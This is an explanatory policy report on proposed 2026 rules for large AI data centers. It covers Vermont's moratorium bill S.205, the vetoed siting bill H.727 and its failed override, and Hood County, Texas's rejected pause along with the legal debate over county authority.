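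Even with a bar on construction in Vermont, data centers in other states could have raised costs for Vermonters. At the February 11 session, a member pointed out that Vermont pays a share of new transmission lines elsewhere in New England, so data centers in Massachusetts could raise Vermont's electricity bills. Testifying for the Department of Public Service, Poor (2026) said in *Initial Testimony of TJ Poor on H.727* that Vermont faces the risks of higher energy prices, capacity shortages and stranded costs even when a data center is in another state.

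The PUC would have sent the study's findings and recommendations to four legislative committees, but the recommendations would have become binding only if the Legislature had passed them into law. The bar would have ended on July 1, 2030, whether or not the Legislature had passed rules by then, unless lawmakers had repealed it earlier.

The report would have arrived almost three and a half years before the bar ended, with four annual legislative sessions in between, which makes the bar's length harder to defend. The study gave S.205 a planning purpose that Michigan's bills lacked, but the bill required no work after January 2027. Four years is also longer than the 32 months that the Supreme Court considered in *Tahoe-Sierra*. Vermont's best answer to a lawsuit might have been that no developer had yet invested in a project the bar would stop.

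### What the senators asked

White presented the bill on January 15. She said a single large AI data center could use up to 5 million gallons of fresh water a day, and she worried about electricity prices. She also wanted to spare small towns from writing their own rules or fighting wealthy companies in court. Towns in her district had already started writing rules. In a letter to the committee, O'Connor (2026), a lawyer in Royalton, described working on a ban there and in neighboring Tunbridge and Bethel.

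S.205 would not have stopped towns from adopting their own bans, and a town worried about a 50 MW project would still have needed its own rules.

Brock thought data centers might be an opportunity as well as a threat, and he asked whether the state could set "hurdles" for them to clear instead of prohibiting them. White replied that she would support solid hurdles but expected them to take time, and she wanted to stop construction first. She added that with that kind of regulation, "we wouldn't need this bill."

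Royle also warned about federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. A December 2025 executive order mostly concerned state regulation of AI software, but it also asked federal advisers for legislative recommendations that could address permitting standards. Royle said Congress would have extensive authority to act because the industry crosses state lines. As a precedent, she mentioned a 2018 Federal Communications Commission order that overrode state moratoriums on small cellular antennas and was upheld by the courts.

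The chair, Ann Cummings, wanted to know whether anyone was actually considering building a data center in Vermont. The state had banned fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, when it had neither to extract, and she did not want to repeat that.

On February 10 the committee heard from two specialists at the National Conference of State Legislatures. The slide deck *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller, 2026) listed moratorium bills in six states, three of which included a study. Vermont's bill had the latest end date of those with a fixed limit. Georgia and South Dakota were considering two-year moratoriums, and Oklahoma was considering a three-year one.

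The senators discussed the bill among themselves the next day. The Golden Dome VT transcript, whose speaker labels are unreliable, records doubts about whether Vermont needed it. One member said this was not a problem the committee had to solve. Others feared that a ban would make the state look unfriendly to technology, or keep Vermont out of a growing business when a technical solution might be close. A supporter answered that states that had offered incentives to data centers now regretted it, so a pause to check the rules was sensible. Another member suggested using specialized regulation to attract secure data centers of 1 or 2 MW, as Vermont had done with captive insurance companies, which insure their own parent firms.

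Several members asked what power the state already had to refuse a project. They were unsure whether a compact site with very high electricity demand would need a permit under Act 250, Vermont's law for reviewing large developments.

Poor told the House on February 12 that under existing law, a utility must confirm that it can serve a new load, and the PUC must approve the tariff or contract. The tariff or contract must make the customer pay all the costs that customer causes. He called the process strong but thought the law should clarify who had jurisdiction.

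The Vermont Senate Committee on Finance's *Agenda* (2026) allotted 20 minutes on February 18 to Gregg Faber, the PUC's legislative liaison. The only published account found of his testimony is an AI-generated summary, Citizen Portal's *PUC witness tells committee the commission can deny large data‑center contracts* (2026). It quotes him as saying of grid connections and special contracts, "We do have that authority to say no." It also reports his caution that the commission had neither dedicated funding nor in-house expertise for a broad investigation. S.205 depended on such an investigation but included no money for it.

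### Where the bill stopped

The bill's last formal step was on January 6, when the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee, and its last listed committee session was on February 18. The Vermont General Assembly's status page and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) give January 6 as the date of the last action. FastDemocracy's *An act relating to a temporary moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) gives February 18 because it counts committee sessions as actions. A separate General Assembly page wrongly reports no meeting history, but the main status page lists sessions on January 15 and February 10, 11 and 18 and names the witnesses.

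The committee did not record why it dropped the bill, but its discussions suggest a reason. On February 11, a member who had heard that a House committee was about to approve its own data center bill suggested waiting for it. That bill, H.727, set conditions for data centers, similar to the hurdles Brock had asked about. *Vermont's Approach to Regulating Data Center Siting*, by the bill's sponsor, Sibilia (2026), described it as "neither a moratorium on data centers nor an open invitation for unchecked development." H.727 also applied from 20 MW, so it would have covered medium-sized projects that S.205 did not.

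The Finance Committee took up H.727 on April 8 and May 12 and scheduled a vote for May 13, according to the Vermont Legislature. Campbell (2026), a law student, had written to the committee that S.205 reflected her values "much more than the House bill."

S.205 cannot carry over into 2027 because Vermont's unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year session. Supporters of a statewide bar will need to introduce a new bill that year.

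## What rules did Vermont's siting bill set, and why did it fail?

Vermont's H.727, the Vermont Sustainable Data Centers Act, would have let developers build data centers of 20 MW or more if they met conditions on electricity costs, location, water and pollution. Representative Laura Sibilia introduced it in January 2026, and both chambers passed it by wide margins. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it on May 28. The next day the House fell seven votes short of overriding the veto.

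Under H.727, a developer could have applied for permits on the day the bill took effect and built after meeting the conditions. The bill contained no ban or pause, but people sometimes group it with moratoriums. The Vermont Natural Resources Council (VNRC), an environmental group that supported the bill, added to the confusion. In *Preparing Vermont for Data Centers* (2026), VNRC described Maine's attempted pause and then wrote that other New England states, including Vermont, were pursuing "similar bans and restrictions."

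### Which data centers it covered

The final version of the bill, which the Vermont Legislature sent to Scott, defined a data center as a facility that "uses or is able to use" at least 20 MW and provides data processing, hosting or related services under a specific federal industry code. So a site with 20 MW of capacity would have qualified even if it normally drew 16 MW.

The industry code excluded other large electricity users from the bill. For example, the bill would not have applied to a chip factory of any size, because it belongs to a different industry. A company running a data center purely for its own operations might also have argued that the code did not cover it, because it was not providing these services to anyone.

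Unlike S.205, H.727 specified when to count several buildings as one project. Every version combined buildings on the same or neighboring sites if they had a common owner or operator. The Senate extended this to sites that were not neighbors but worked as "a single integrated operation." Two 12 MW buildings on opposite sides of a town, run through one management system, would have counted as a 24 MW data center.

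Vermont's existing data centers were all smaller than 20 MW, and H.727 would have applied to them only if they expanded to that size. The bill would have covered the larger version of the failed St. Albans project but not the smaller one. VNRC compared the electricity needs of a 20 MW site to those of 35,000 electric vehicles. Vermont had slightly fewer than 21,000 electric vehicles registered in January 2026.

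### The contract for electricity

The developer would have needed a "large load service equity contract" with the local utility, and the Public Utility Commission (PUC) would have had to approve it. The contract was meant to keep other customers from paying for the data center. It had to:

- last at least 10 years
- charge the data center in proportion to the cost of serving it, including a share of the cost of the existing network
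- insulate other customers from all the costs of the data center, including new power plants and lines
- set a minimum payment based on projected electricity use, and a charge for demand above the projection
- require enough collateral to prevent stranded costs
- commit the data center to cutting or shifting its use when the grid needed it, and set procedures for reducing its supply in an emergency

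Suppose a utility spends $30 million to connect a data center that signs a 10-year contract but closes after four years. The owner would still owe the minimum payment for the remaining six years. If the owner went bankrupt, the utility could use the collateral.

Under the bill, the utility and the developer would have negotiated the minimum payment and the amount of collateral, subject to the PUC's approval. Michigan's Senate Bill 1047, by comparison, set a percentage for the minimum payment.

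A Green Mountain Power representative told a House committee in March that the bill did "a really good job" of establishing protections, according to a machine-generated transcript from Golden Dome VT. She said the contract would clarify the existing rule that customers pay the costs they cause.

Before approving a contract, the PUC had to find that it would promote "the general good of the State." It also had to find that the terms:

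- would not harm the stability, efficiency, reliability or resiliency of the power system
- would bring an economic benefit to the state and its residents
- were consistent with the utility's plan for obtaining power at least cost
- were consistent with the state's electrical energy plan, unless there was good reason to depart from it
- would ensure that existing or planned transmission lines could serve the site economically, without undue harm to other customers
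- were consistent with the state's environmental justice policy

The Senate required the commission to explain each finding in writing. The economic benefit test may have been the hardest to pass, because a developer would have had to show that the project helped Vermont, not just that it did no harm. In February, Poor, testifying for the Department of Public Service, had suggested stating that the test included effects on energy costs and on the region's power supply, but the final text did not define "economic benefit."

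### Permission to build at a site

H.727 also required a permit under Act 250, the state's development review law. District commissions grant these permits based on criteria that include noise, air and water quality, farmland, wildlife habitat, traffic, local services and consistency with town plans, according to *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto* (James, 2026). Kathleen James, a Democrat, chaired the House energy committee.

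The bill relied on the general Act 250 criteria and set no decibel limit on noise or minimum distance from homes, so neighbors would have had to argue about noise case by case.

Existing law does not require every large data center to go through this review. The triggers in the Vermont Land Use Review Board's *Land Use Review Board Comments on H.727* (2026) depend largely on land. They include:

- a parcel of more than 10 acres in a town with permanent zoning and subdivision rules
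- a parcel of more than 1 acre in a town that lacks either set of rules or has chosen the stricter threshold
- a parcel that already has an Act 250 permit
- a site at or above 2,500 feet of elevation

A data center can use a lot of electricity on a small parcel. James described a 20 MW site as about the size of a big-box store and a typical data center as about the size of two football fields, or roughly 2.6 acres. A building that size could fit on a parcel of 10 acres or less, so in a town with full zoning rules it might avoid Act 250 unless another trigger applied.

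H.727 would have closed this gap by automatically requiring an Act 250 permit for a data center of 20 MW or more. The Senate extended the requirement to "Tier 1A" areas, built-up places that Vermont otherwise exempts from Act 250. The Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *H.727 (Vetoed)* (2026) describes the final permit requirement as "without exception."

### Energy design and the annual payment

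Before applying for an Act 250 permit, a developer would have had to analyze the site with the local utility and the state's energy efficiency utility. The analysis would have covered whether the data center could meet energy standards, host renewable power and batteries, and send waste heat to nearby buildings.

The data center would then have had to build as much on-site renewable generation as was "technically feasible." This standard did not mention cost, so it could have been expensive to meet. Fuel-burning generators could have run only during power failures and interruptions. The data center would also have had to join a virtual power plant, a network of batteries, solar panels and adjustable equipment that software coordinates to support the grid. If no utility program was available, it would have had to set up its own.

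Jigar Shah, former head of the US Department of Energy's loan program, testified that on-site storage, virtual power plants and limits on fossil-fuel backup were the right tools for Vermont, according to the Conservation Law Foundation's *Vermont Legislature Passes One of the Nation’s Strongest Data Center Laws* (2026).

The most disputed requirement was the "energy transformation payment." Each year the data center would have paid into a fund managed by its utility:

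60% × annual electricity use × a rate set in Vermont's renewable energy law

Utilities pay this rate when they fall short of certain clean energy requirements. The utility would have spent the money on projects that reduce fossil fuel use, near the data center where feasible. The Vermont Public Interest Research Group (VPIRG), which lobbied for the Senate's changes, gives home weatherization, heat pumps and electric vehicle charging as examples in *Vermont’s Data Center Bill Clears Senate Committee 5-0*.

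In a letter to the Senate committee on May 8, Poor (2026) put the payment at about $6 million a year. He did not give the size of the data center, but the figure is plausible for one at the 20 MW threshold, which would use about 140 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year by Edgerly Walsh's estimate:

140 million kWh × 60% = 84 million kWh

$6 million ÷ 84 million kWh = about 7 cents per kWh

The payment would have added an average of about 4.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour the site used. A 100 MW data center with the same pattern of use would have paid about $30 million a year.

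### Water and PFAS

The bill would have required any data center that used water for cooling to have a closed-loop system, which recirculates the same water. A district commission could have approved another kind of system only if it used no more water than a comparable closed loop. This Senate rule was stricter than the House's, which had allowed an exception wherever a closed loop was not feasible, without that limit on water use.

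Vermont normally requires a permit to withdraw more than 57,600 gallons of groundwater a day. Under H.727, a data center would have needed one to withdraw any groundwater for cooling. It would also have needed a permit to take cooling water from a river or lake, and would have had to stop withdrawals in a drought. If it proposed to take more than 150,000 gallons of surface water a day, the Agency of Natural Resources would have had to study the effects on water quality, aquatic life, streambanks and wetlands. James wrote that a typical data center can use 300,000 gallons a day, although a closed-loop system should use far less.

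The bill also dealt with PFAS, a large group of synthetic chemicals that persist in the environment. The House version prohibited data centers from adding PFAS to the water they discharged. The Senate replaced this with a requirement that data centers test their discharges into rivers, lakes and other surface waters and meet Vermont's water quality standards. If the state had no standard for PFAS, a data center that drew its cooling water from the ground or a surface source could not discharge water with more PFAS than it had taken in.

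The comparison with intake water did not cover data centers supplied by a town water system. If one of these discharged into a river and Vermont had no PFAS standard, the bill set no numerical limit on PFAS, but the Senate asked the Secretary of Natural Resources to recommend a standard by January 1, 2027. The agency expected reviewing PFAS data to take noticeably more staff time, according to the Vermont Joint Fiscal Office's *H.727 Fiscal Note*.

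The Senate loosened two other water rules. It dropped a House requirement for a state certificate based on federal Clean Water Act criteria as of January 1, 2026, which would have preserved those criteria in Vermont even if the federal government later weakened them. The Senate version also would have required the district commission in an Act 250 hearing to presume that a project would not cause undue water pollution if the agency had issued it a surface water withdrawal permit after the study for large users. Opponents could still have tried to prove otherwise.

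Despathy (2026), in *Extraction of cash, extortion, and pollution killed the data center bill*, compared this presumption to regulating the faucet and ignoring the drain. She works for Vermonters for a Clean Environment, a group that had supported the House bill. Her objection has some force, because a study of the effects of a site's water withdrawals provides little information about its discharges. But her claim that the provision allowed pollution goes too far, because the data center would still have needed discharge permits and had to follow the PFAS rules.

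### Reports, reviews and closure

Starting within three months of opening, a data center would have had to report quarterly on its energy use, water use and peak daily use. It would also have had to itemize its payments toward shared infrastructure. The Senate's version would have made these reports public records. Starting in January 2028, the Department of Public Service would have reported to lawmakers each year on the industry's effects, once at least one data center had signed a contract.

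The Senate amended the bill to require the PUC to review each contract at least every two years, and sooner if it had good cause, to check that the data center was complying.

The bill left the rules for closing a site unfinished. Sibilia's original version would have required the PUC to consider decommissioning before approving a project. Later versions would instead have required the Commissioner of Public Service to draft legislation by December 15, 2026. The draft had to cover a closure plan, a bond or other financial guarantee, a timetable, site cleanup and the destruction of sensitive storage devices. Until lawmakers enacted those rules, H.727 would not have required a developer to set aside money for cleanup. The collateral in the electricity contract was for the cost of equipment the utility had built, not for cleanup.

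### How the bill changed between February and May

| | As introduced | Passed by the House | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity terms | Separate customer class and tariff, plus contract rules | Contract approved by the PUC | Contract approved by the PUC |
| Minimum contract length | 10 years | None | 10 years |
| Costs to other customers | Reduce the risk of unwarranted costs | Reduce the risk of unwarranted costs | Insulate them from all costs |
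| Approval of the site | PUC certificate | Act 250 permit | Act 250 permit, including in Tier 1A areas |
| Cooling | No specific system | Closed loop unless not feasible | Closed loop, or a system using no more water |
| PFAS discharges | No specific rule | No added PFAS | State standards or, in some cases, the level in intake water |
| Special tax or payment | Study of taxes and other funding | None | Annual energy transformation payment |
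| Regular contract reviews | None | None | At least every two years |

State regulators asked for most of the House's changes. The original bill would have required the Vermont Public Utility Commission (PUC) to develop 17 tariffs in advance. In *Recommended Changes to H.727*, dated February 6, 2026, the PUC asked instead for individual contracts with no fixed minimum length. Poor agreed, saying that a shorter or longer contract might suit other customers better.

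Poor also wanted the decision about a site's location to stay with Act 250, because its district commissions gave local people more say than the PUC would. He asked lawmakers to drop the section on funding state and local benefits, because he thought it signaled that Vermont would tax data centers differently from other electricity users. The House followed all of his advice and passed the bill by voice vote in March.

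Environmental groups had more influence in the Senate. Edgerly Walsh of VPIRG described the House's approach as "gap filling" and the Senate's as adding "redundant safeguards." VPIRG and its allies had pushed for the wording that protected other customers from all costs. They argued that utilities and regulators needed unambiguous language when dealing with companies worth billions or trillions of dollars.

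The Senate passed its version 26–3 on May 15. Four days later the Vermont Land Use Review Board (2026), which oversees Act 250, asked the House to edit parts of the new energy section. The board wanted the PUC to review electricity supply and Act 250 commissions to review site design, without duplicating each other's work. The House accepted the Senate's text on May 20, again by a nearly unanimous voice vote, and the site analysis stayed in the bill.

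Data center developers had little visible part in the debate over the bill. The Vermont Legislature's witness list includes utilities, regulators, environmental groups, the business group Associated Industries of Vermont and a lobbyist for the information company RELX, but no developer of large data centers. The public record therefore contains little direct evidence of whether a developer would have accepted the final terms.

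### The argument over the payment

Poor told the Senate committee that the Department of Public Service, part of Scott's administration, would oppose H.727 because of the energy transformation payment. He said the rest of the electricity section improved on protections that were already strong, but he called the payment an "extraction of cash" that would discourage new businesses in general. He also doubted that it would reduce emissions quickly.

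Poor suggested instead requiring data centers to bring their own new power supply, all of it from emission-free sources. He thought this would do more to protect other customers because it would add electricity to a region where new supply is limited. He also offered to accept the bill if the committee deleted the payment. The senators had published the provision only the day before, but Poor understood that it was already too late to change it.

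VPIRG had originally asked lawmakers to require that data centers run entirely on newly built renewable energy, a proposal close to Poor's alternative. But senators heard that the Trump administration's actions were slowing new renewable projects, and they feared that developers would be unable to comply. The committee chose the payment as a compromise, then approved the bill 5–0.

Poor's plan might have met the same obstacle, although "non-emitting" could include nuclear power as well as renewables. The disagreement was partly about timing, because a data center could have started paying in its first year, while new power plants might have taken years to build. But Poor's plan would have dealt more directly with the supply shortage.

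### Scott's veto

Scott explained his veto in a letter to the General Assembly, which Vermont Business Magazine published in full in *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*. He said he shared some of the public's concerns about data centers but thought existing law was strong enough. He cited Act 250, PUC oversight, environmental permits, energy siting rules and local zoning, and warned against "new and unnecessary regulatory systems."

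He also feared that the bill would set a precedent affecting other industries that need a lot of power, such as semiconductor manufacturing and clean technology. He wrote that Vermont could lose current or future jobs to other states. If lawmakers wanted a data center law, he said, they should start with something closer to the House version and make "additional and substantial changes" to protect the rest of the economy.

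Scott was right that Vermont already had considerable power over large projects, but a compact data center could avoid Act 250 altogether. His letter did not address this gap. His own department had told lawmakers in February that the law could be clearer about who had jurisdiction.

The argument about other industries is harder to assess. James replied that H.727 regulated "data centers, and data centers alone," and the bill's definition supports her. A semiconductor company would not have had to make the payment or sign the special contract. But Scott was concerned that investors in other industries might see the bill and expect Vermont to impose similar charges on them later. He gave no example of a company that had reconsidered an investment because of the bill.

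Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, praised the veto. It said the bill would have created one of the country's most restrictive and uncertain regulatory environments for data centers, with costly mandates and "punitive fees." The bill left the minimum payment, the collateral and the meaning of economic benefit to later decisions, so a developer would have had difficulty estimating its costs. But Sibilia said in her explanation of the bill that it offered developers a predictable process.

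Supporters of the bill also disputed Scott's preference for the House version. Edgerly Walsh (2026) argued in *Scott's veto reasoning doesn't hold up* that the final bill did more to protect electricity customers and cut pollution. The final bill was clearly stronger on electricity, since it insulated other customers from all costs and added a minimum contract length. The comparison is mixed on water, because the Senate tightened the cooling rule but dropped the outright ban on adding PFAS.

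Some critics of the final bill did not want weaker rules. Despathy thought the Senate had ruined a good bill and blamed Anne Watson, chair of the Senate natural resources committee, for refusing to compromise on the payment. *Vermonters deserve honesty about the failure of the data center bill* (Smith, 2026) also attributed the failure to a Senate addition. Scott's letter did not mention the payment specifically. His call for substantial changes even to the House version suggests that removing the payment might not have been enough to win his signature.

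### The failed override

The House voted on May 29, the last day of the session. The Vermont General Assembly's *Roll Call Vote Record* (2026) shows 83 votes in favor of overriding the veto, 52 against and 15 members absent. An override needs two-thirds of the members present, as the Addison Independent explained during an earlier round of vetoes:

83 + 52 = 135 members voting

135 × 2/3 = 90 votes needed

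90 − 83 = 7 votes short

The override would have failed even if all 15 absent members had voted for the bill. With all 150 members present, it would have needed 100 votes and received 98.

All 52 of those members were Republicans, and no Republican present voted to override, according to Vermont Business Magazine. Every Democrat, Progressive and independent present voted for the bill. Because the House fell short of two-thirds, the bill failed despite the Senate's 26–3 majority.

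James accused Republicans of changing their votes after Scott's veto. Many must have done so if the earlier House votes were nearly unanimous, but the number is unknown because voice votes do not record how each member voted. According to *Correcting the record on the Data Center Bill* (Edgerly Walsh, 2026), some representatives explained that the final bill was "worse" than the one the House had originally passed. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the House's acceptance of the final version on May 20 with little dissent. The bill did not change between that vote and the override vote, but by then the governor had publicly opposed it.

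### Building a large data center in Vermont without H.727

A developer can still propose a data center of any size in Vermont. Under the rules that Poor described to the House in February, the developer must buy electricity from the utility that serves the area. If the utility lacks the capacity for a connection below 115 kilovolts, the developer pays for the equipment needed to connect.

A very large site may connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system. The PUC and ISO New England, which operates the regional grid, must then determine that the connection would not harm the system, or that upgrades would prevent the harm. ISO New England has no standard procedure for such customers, but Poor expected it to adapt the one it uses for power plants. A developer could also ask the PUC for permission to become a "self-managed utility."

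The PUC does not necessarily review a separate contract for each large customer. Green Mountain Power has an approved tariff, Rate 70, for commercial and industrial customers that connect to the transmission system and need more than 10 MW. These customers must pay for any transmission upgrades they require. A 20 MW data center could apparently use this tariff without a special contract. H.727 would have required a contract in every case, along with the minimum payment and collateral.

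The developer must also follow local zoning and obtain any environmental permits that apply. It needs an Act 250 permit only if the project meets one of the existing triggers. No rule specific to data centers requires closed-loop cooling, public quarterly reports or a contribution to local energy projects. The PUC could ask for some of H.727's financial protections when it reviews a special contract, but it could not use that review to bring a small parcel under Act 250. The veto therefore probably left a larger gap in siting rules than in electricity rules.

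### Plans for 2027

Like S.205, H.727 cannot carry over into 2027, so lawmakers will have to introduce a new bill. They cannot count on having its reports on PFAS, decommissioning and the renewable energy market, because the requirement to prepare them failed with the bill.

As far as public records show, supporters had not announced the text of a replacement bill by early December. Despathy called for the next legislature to combine Act 250 with rules written specifically for data centers. The House version would be an obvious starting point, since both Scott and some of his environmental critics preferred it. Lawmakers could add Poor's requirement for new clean power instead of the payment, but they would have to decide whether developers could realistically meet it.

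As of September, Scott still said that Vermont needed no new state rules for data centers, according to Robinson (2026), in *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*. That month his natural resources secretary, Julie Moore, testified before a congressional committee in favor of a federal bill on data centers' water use, which would direct states to limit how much of the cost falls on consumers. Moore said she supported making data center owners help pay for the centers' effects on water infrastructure and studying the effects on nearby water sources. Two leading supporters of H.727 said her testimony surprised them, since the vetoed bill had contained similar measures.

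## Did Texas counties have the power to pause data centers?

Most Texas counties probably had no power to pause data centers in 2026, because no state law gave them one. Hood County had a better case because a 1999 law lets its commissioners regulate several aspects of development to protect Lake Granbury and the Brazos River, but the law does not list a moratorium among those powers. In February the commissioners twice rejected a six-month pause, and the county asked Attorney General Ken Paxton whether it could lawfully adopt one.

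### The projects in Hood County

Hood County has about 62,000 residents. Its commissioners court consists of four commissioners and a county judge, who presides and votes. All five were Republicans.

Developers had proposed at least four data centers in the county by February 10. The best known was Comanche Circle, which Sailfish, a Florida developer, planned near the small town of Tolar and the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. The Texas Tribune described nine data center campuses on roughly 2,600 acres, with a combined capacity of up to 5 GW. That maximum is more than three times the demand of Michigan's Saline project and more than five times Vermont's winter peak.

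In June, The Texas Tribune's *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (2026) gave lower figures. It put the site at 2,100 acres and reported the developer's estimate that Comanche Circle and two smaller Sailfish projects could together use up to 3 GW.

Estimates of water use differed even more. Residents warned that Comanche Circle could need 1 million gallons a day. A local water district's minutes recorded a request for 95 million gallons to fill the system, then 150,000 gallons a day. Ryan Hughes, Sailfish's founder, later said that the number given to the district was wrong and that his three projects combined would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day.

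Supporters of a pause wanted time to resolve questions like these. In December 2025 the county's development commission, a citizen advisory group, recommended a moratorium while the county wrote new rules. The commissioners set the idea aside in January and conditionally approved Comanche Circle's concept plan, with more detailed plans to follow. Commissioner Dave Eagle cast the only vote against it.

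### What the six-month pause would have done

In a draft order dated January 29, the Hood County Commissioners Court (2026) proposed a pause of up to six months on "Industrial Development." The term covered factories, warehouses, mines, power plants and energy storage as well as data centers. The order applied to "large" projects but set no minimum size in acres or megawatts.

County staff would have stopped accepting concept plans, site development plans and permit applications for these projects. They would have returned any new application with its fee. Meanwhile, the county would have hired environmental and planning consultants to help the development commission revise the county's strategic plan and development rules. Like Vermont's S.205, the order therefore had a planning purpose.

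A complete application that reached the county before the commissioners approved the order could have gone ahead under the old rules. The Texas Tribune reported that the pause could have affected four projects, but this exemption would have limited its effect. Comanche Circle already had conditional approval for its concept plan. If Sailfish had filed the project's detailed site plan during the pause, the county could have treated it as a new application and returned it.

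The draft was also inconsistent. One clause let earlier applications proceed, but another barred the county from accepting or approving any industrial concept plan or site development plan during the pause. In a dispute over a pending application, the developer and an opponent could each have cited a clause in their favor.

Under the order, developers could have asked for a waiver and argued that the harms it described were not relevant to their site, but the commissioners could not have granted a waiver on that basis alone. They would first have needed credible evidence that the project was not industrial development, or that the delay took away a vested property right or all economically viable use of the land.

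The order would also have added to the county's permanent regulations a statement that state law authorized "the enacting of a moratorium on any type of development" while the county adapted its rules to new kinds of projects. The commissioners would thus have claimed a power they could use again, including on projects other than data centers.

### The letter and the first vote

On February 10, dozens of residents spoke at a hearing on the order, most in favor. About eight hours in, county attorney Matthew Mills read aloud a letter to Paxton from state senator Paul Bettencourt and state representative Jared Patterson, both Republicans. Its subject line was "Proposed Illegal County Moratorium on Development," according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County's proposed moratorium on data centers squashed by Texas senator*.

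The lawmakers asked Paxton to investigate any county that adopted a moratorium and to "explore any necessary legal actions." Bettencourt and Patterson wrote that the Senate Committee on Local Government, which Bettencourt chaired, would monitor the counties. If necessary, it would consider legislation to give private parties remedies against an "ultra vires" act, meaning one beyond a government's legal authority. Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers* quotes both passages.

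The commissioners then rejected the pause. County Judge Ron Massingill and commissioners Kevin Andrews and Jack Wilson voted against it, and Eagle and Nannette Samuelson voted for it.

Eagle suspected that someone had arranged for the letter to arrive that day. Bettencourt denied having any contact with the commissioners before the vote. He said his office had heard about similar proposals in several counties and had started drafting the letter weeks earlier, according to KERA News' *Hood County to consider another data center moratorium despite potential legal concerns*.

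The letter made a lawsuit look more likely, but it may not have changed the result. For weeks, Mills had advised against a moratorium. "I don't believe you have the authority to do a moratorium period," he told the commissioners. Massingill and Andrews had also argued during the meeting that Texas counties had little power to restrict development and that the county could not afford the lawsuits a pause might bring.

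### The second vote

Eagle and Samuelson put the pause back on the agenda for February 24. This time Andrews spoke at length against it. He pointed out that Mills, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm specializing in development rules had all concluded that the county could not impose a moratorium. Eagle replied that the law was a "grey area" because no other county had a statute like Hood County's.

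State representative David Cook, a Republican from Mansfield, attended and told the commissioners that they did have the power. According to Texas Scorecard, he recommended a four-month moratorium during which they would withdraw conditional approvals, draft development standards and appoint a committee to carry them out. He said the commissioners court had adopted a four-month moratorium before and that its actions had a "presumption of validity," meaning a challenger would have to show they were unlawful.

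The county's earlier moratorium does not establish that it had the legal power to impose one, unless a court upheld it. A government can use the presumption of validity to defend how it used a power, but only if the Legislature granted that power. Cook's advice to withdraw approvals would also have made the pause riskier, because a developer that loses an approval can show a court a more specific injury than one that has to wait to apply.

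The vote was again 3–2, with the same members on each side. The Hood County Commissioners' Court then unanimously asked Governor Greg Abbott to call a special legislative session on data centers. Its *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* (2026) was based on one that the Texas Republican Party's executive committee had adopted on February 7. The committee opposed new data centers that consumed large amounts of water through evaporative cooling until the state had enforceable safeguards for water, the electrical grid and public health.

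### The argument that counties lacked the power

Bettencourt and Patterson's argument had four steps:

1. Counties are subdivisions of the state and have only the powers that the Texas Constitution or a statute gives them.
2. No provision gives counties the power to impose a development moratorium.
3. When the Legislature tightened the rules for moratoriums in 2025, through House Bill 2559, it regulated only cities because counties had no such power.
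4. The attorney general's office had already advised that a broad county moratorium would probably exceed a commissioners court's authority.

Neither side disputed that Texas counties have only the powers delegated to them, but the lawmakers stated this principle too strictly. They wrote that a county could not claim a power unless the constitution or a statute "expressly conferred" it. Texas courts also recognize powers that are necessarily implied by express ones, as the Office of the Attorney General of Texas' *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) explains, citing Texas Supreme Court decisions from 2003 and 2020. This makes little difference for most counties, because they have few express powers over development that could imply a power to pause it, but Hood County has several.

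### What House Bill 2559 requires of cities

House Bill 2559, which Patterson wrote and Bettencourt sponsored in the Senate, took effect on September 1, 2025. Texas cities could already pause development, but they had to follow different procedures for residential and commercial property. Patterson told a House committee that this difference denied developers fair treatment and transparency, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis H.B. 2559*.

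Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2559*, a city must now:

- publish notice in a newspaper at least 30 days before a hearing, and send it by certified mail to anyone who has formally asked for it within the previous two years
- hold two public hearings at least 30 days apart
- begin its final decision within 12 days of the second hearing
- read the ordinance at least twice, with 28 days or more between readings
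- approve it by three-fourths of all members of the city council

The law also removed a provision that had let a temporary moratorium begin on the fifth business day after a city published its notice. A city could previously stop accepting applications while it was still holding hearings. Now, even if it schedules every step as early as possible, it must wait about three months:

30 days to the first hearing + 30 days to the second + 28 days between readings = 88 days

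Developers can use those 88 days to file applications before the pause begins. The pause expires after 90 days unless the council holds another hearing and adopts written findings. The findings must identify the problem, describe the progress made, set a definite end date and summarize evidence that the city will solve the problem by then. A moratorium cannot last more than 180 days, including extensions. The city must then wait two years before adopting another that addresses the same harm, type of property or area.

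Hood County's order had much looser terms:

| | City under House Bill 2559 | Hood County's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearings | At least two | One |
| Votes needed on a five-member body | Four | Three |
| When it takes effect | At least 88 days after notice | Immediately on approval |
| Initial length | 90 days | Up to six months |
| Maximum length | 180 days | Six months |
| Wait before another pause | Two years in similar cases | None stated |

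Six months from February 10 would have been 181 days, one day over the limit for a city.

According to Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?*, the lawmakers wrote that House Bill 2559 left out counties because counties "lack the legal authority to directly or indirectly impose development moratoria." The omission alone is weak evidence that counties lacked this power, because the bill amended a set of rules for cities and would probably have left out counties either way. The committee's analysis of the bill does not discuss county powers. Bettencourt and Patterson could explain what they intended, but courts usually give little weight to what legislators say about a law after passing it.

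The comparison with cities is more persuasive. Texas generally gives cities more power over land than it gives counties, and in 2025 House Bill 2559 set detailed limits on city moratoriums. It would be odd if a county could adopt a longer initial pause than a city, with fewer hearings and a smaller majority. Still, lawmakers in 1999 could have decided that Hood County needed unusual powers because it had an important watershed, and the 2025 bill did not amend that county's law.

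### The 2023 opinion on a solar moratorium

The attorney general's earlier advice was apparently AC-0003, issued on August 16, 2023. Franklin County's attorney had asked whether the county could adopt a moratorium on commercial solar projects. The moratorium would have stopped companies from building or operating large solar facilities, or testing possible sites.

Franklin County had relied mainly on its authority over roads. The attorney general's office agreed that counties have substantial power over road construction, traffic and heavy vehicles, and that solar developers must obey valid road rules. But it concluded that a court would probably reject a moratorium based on those powers if it covered anything other than the use of county roads.

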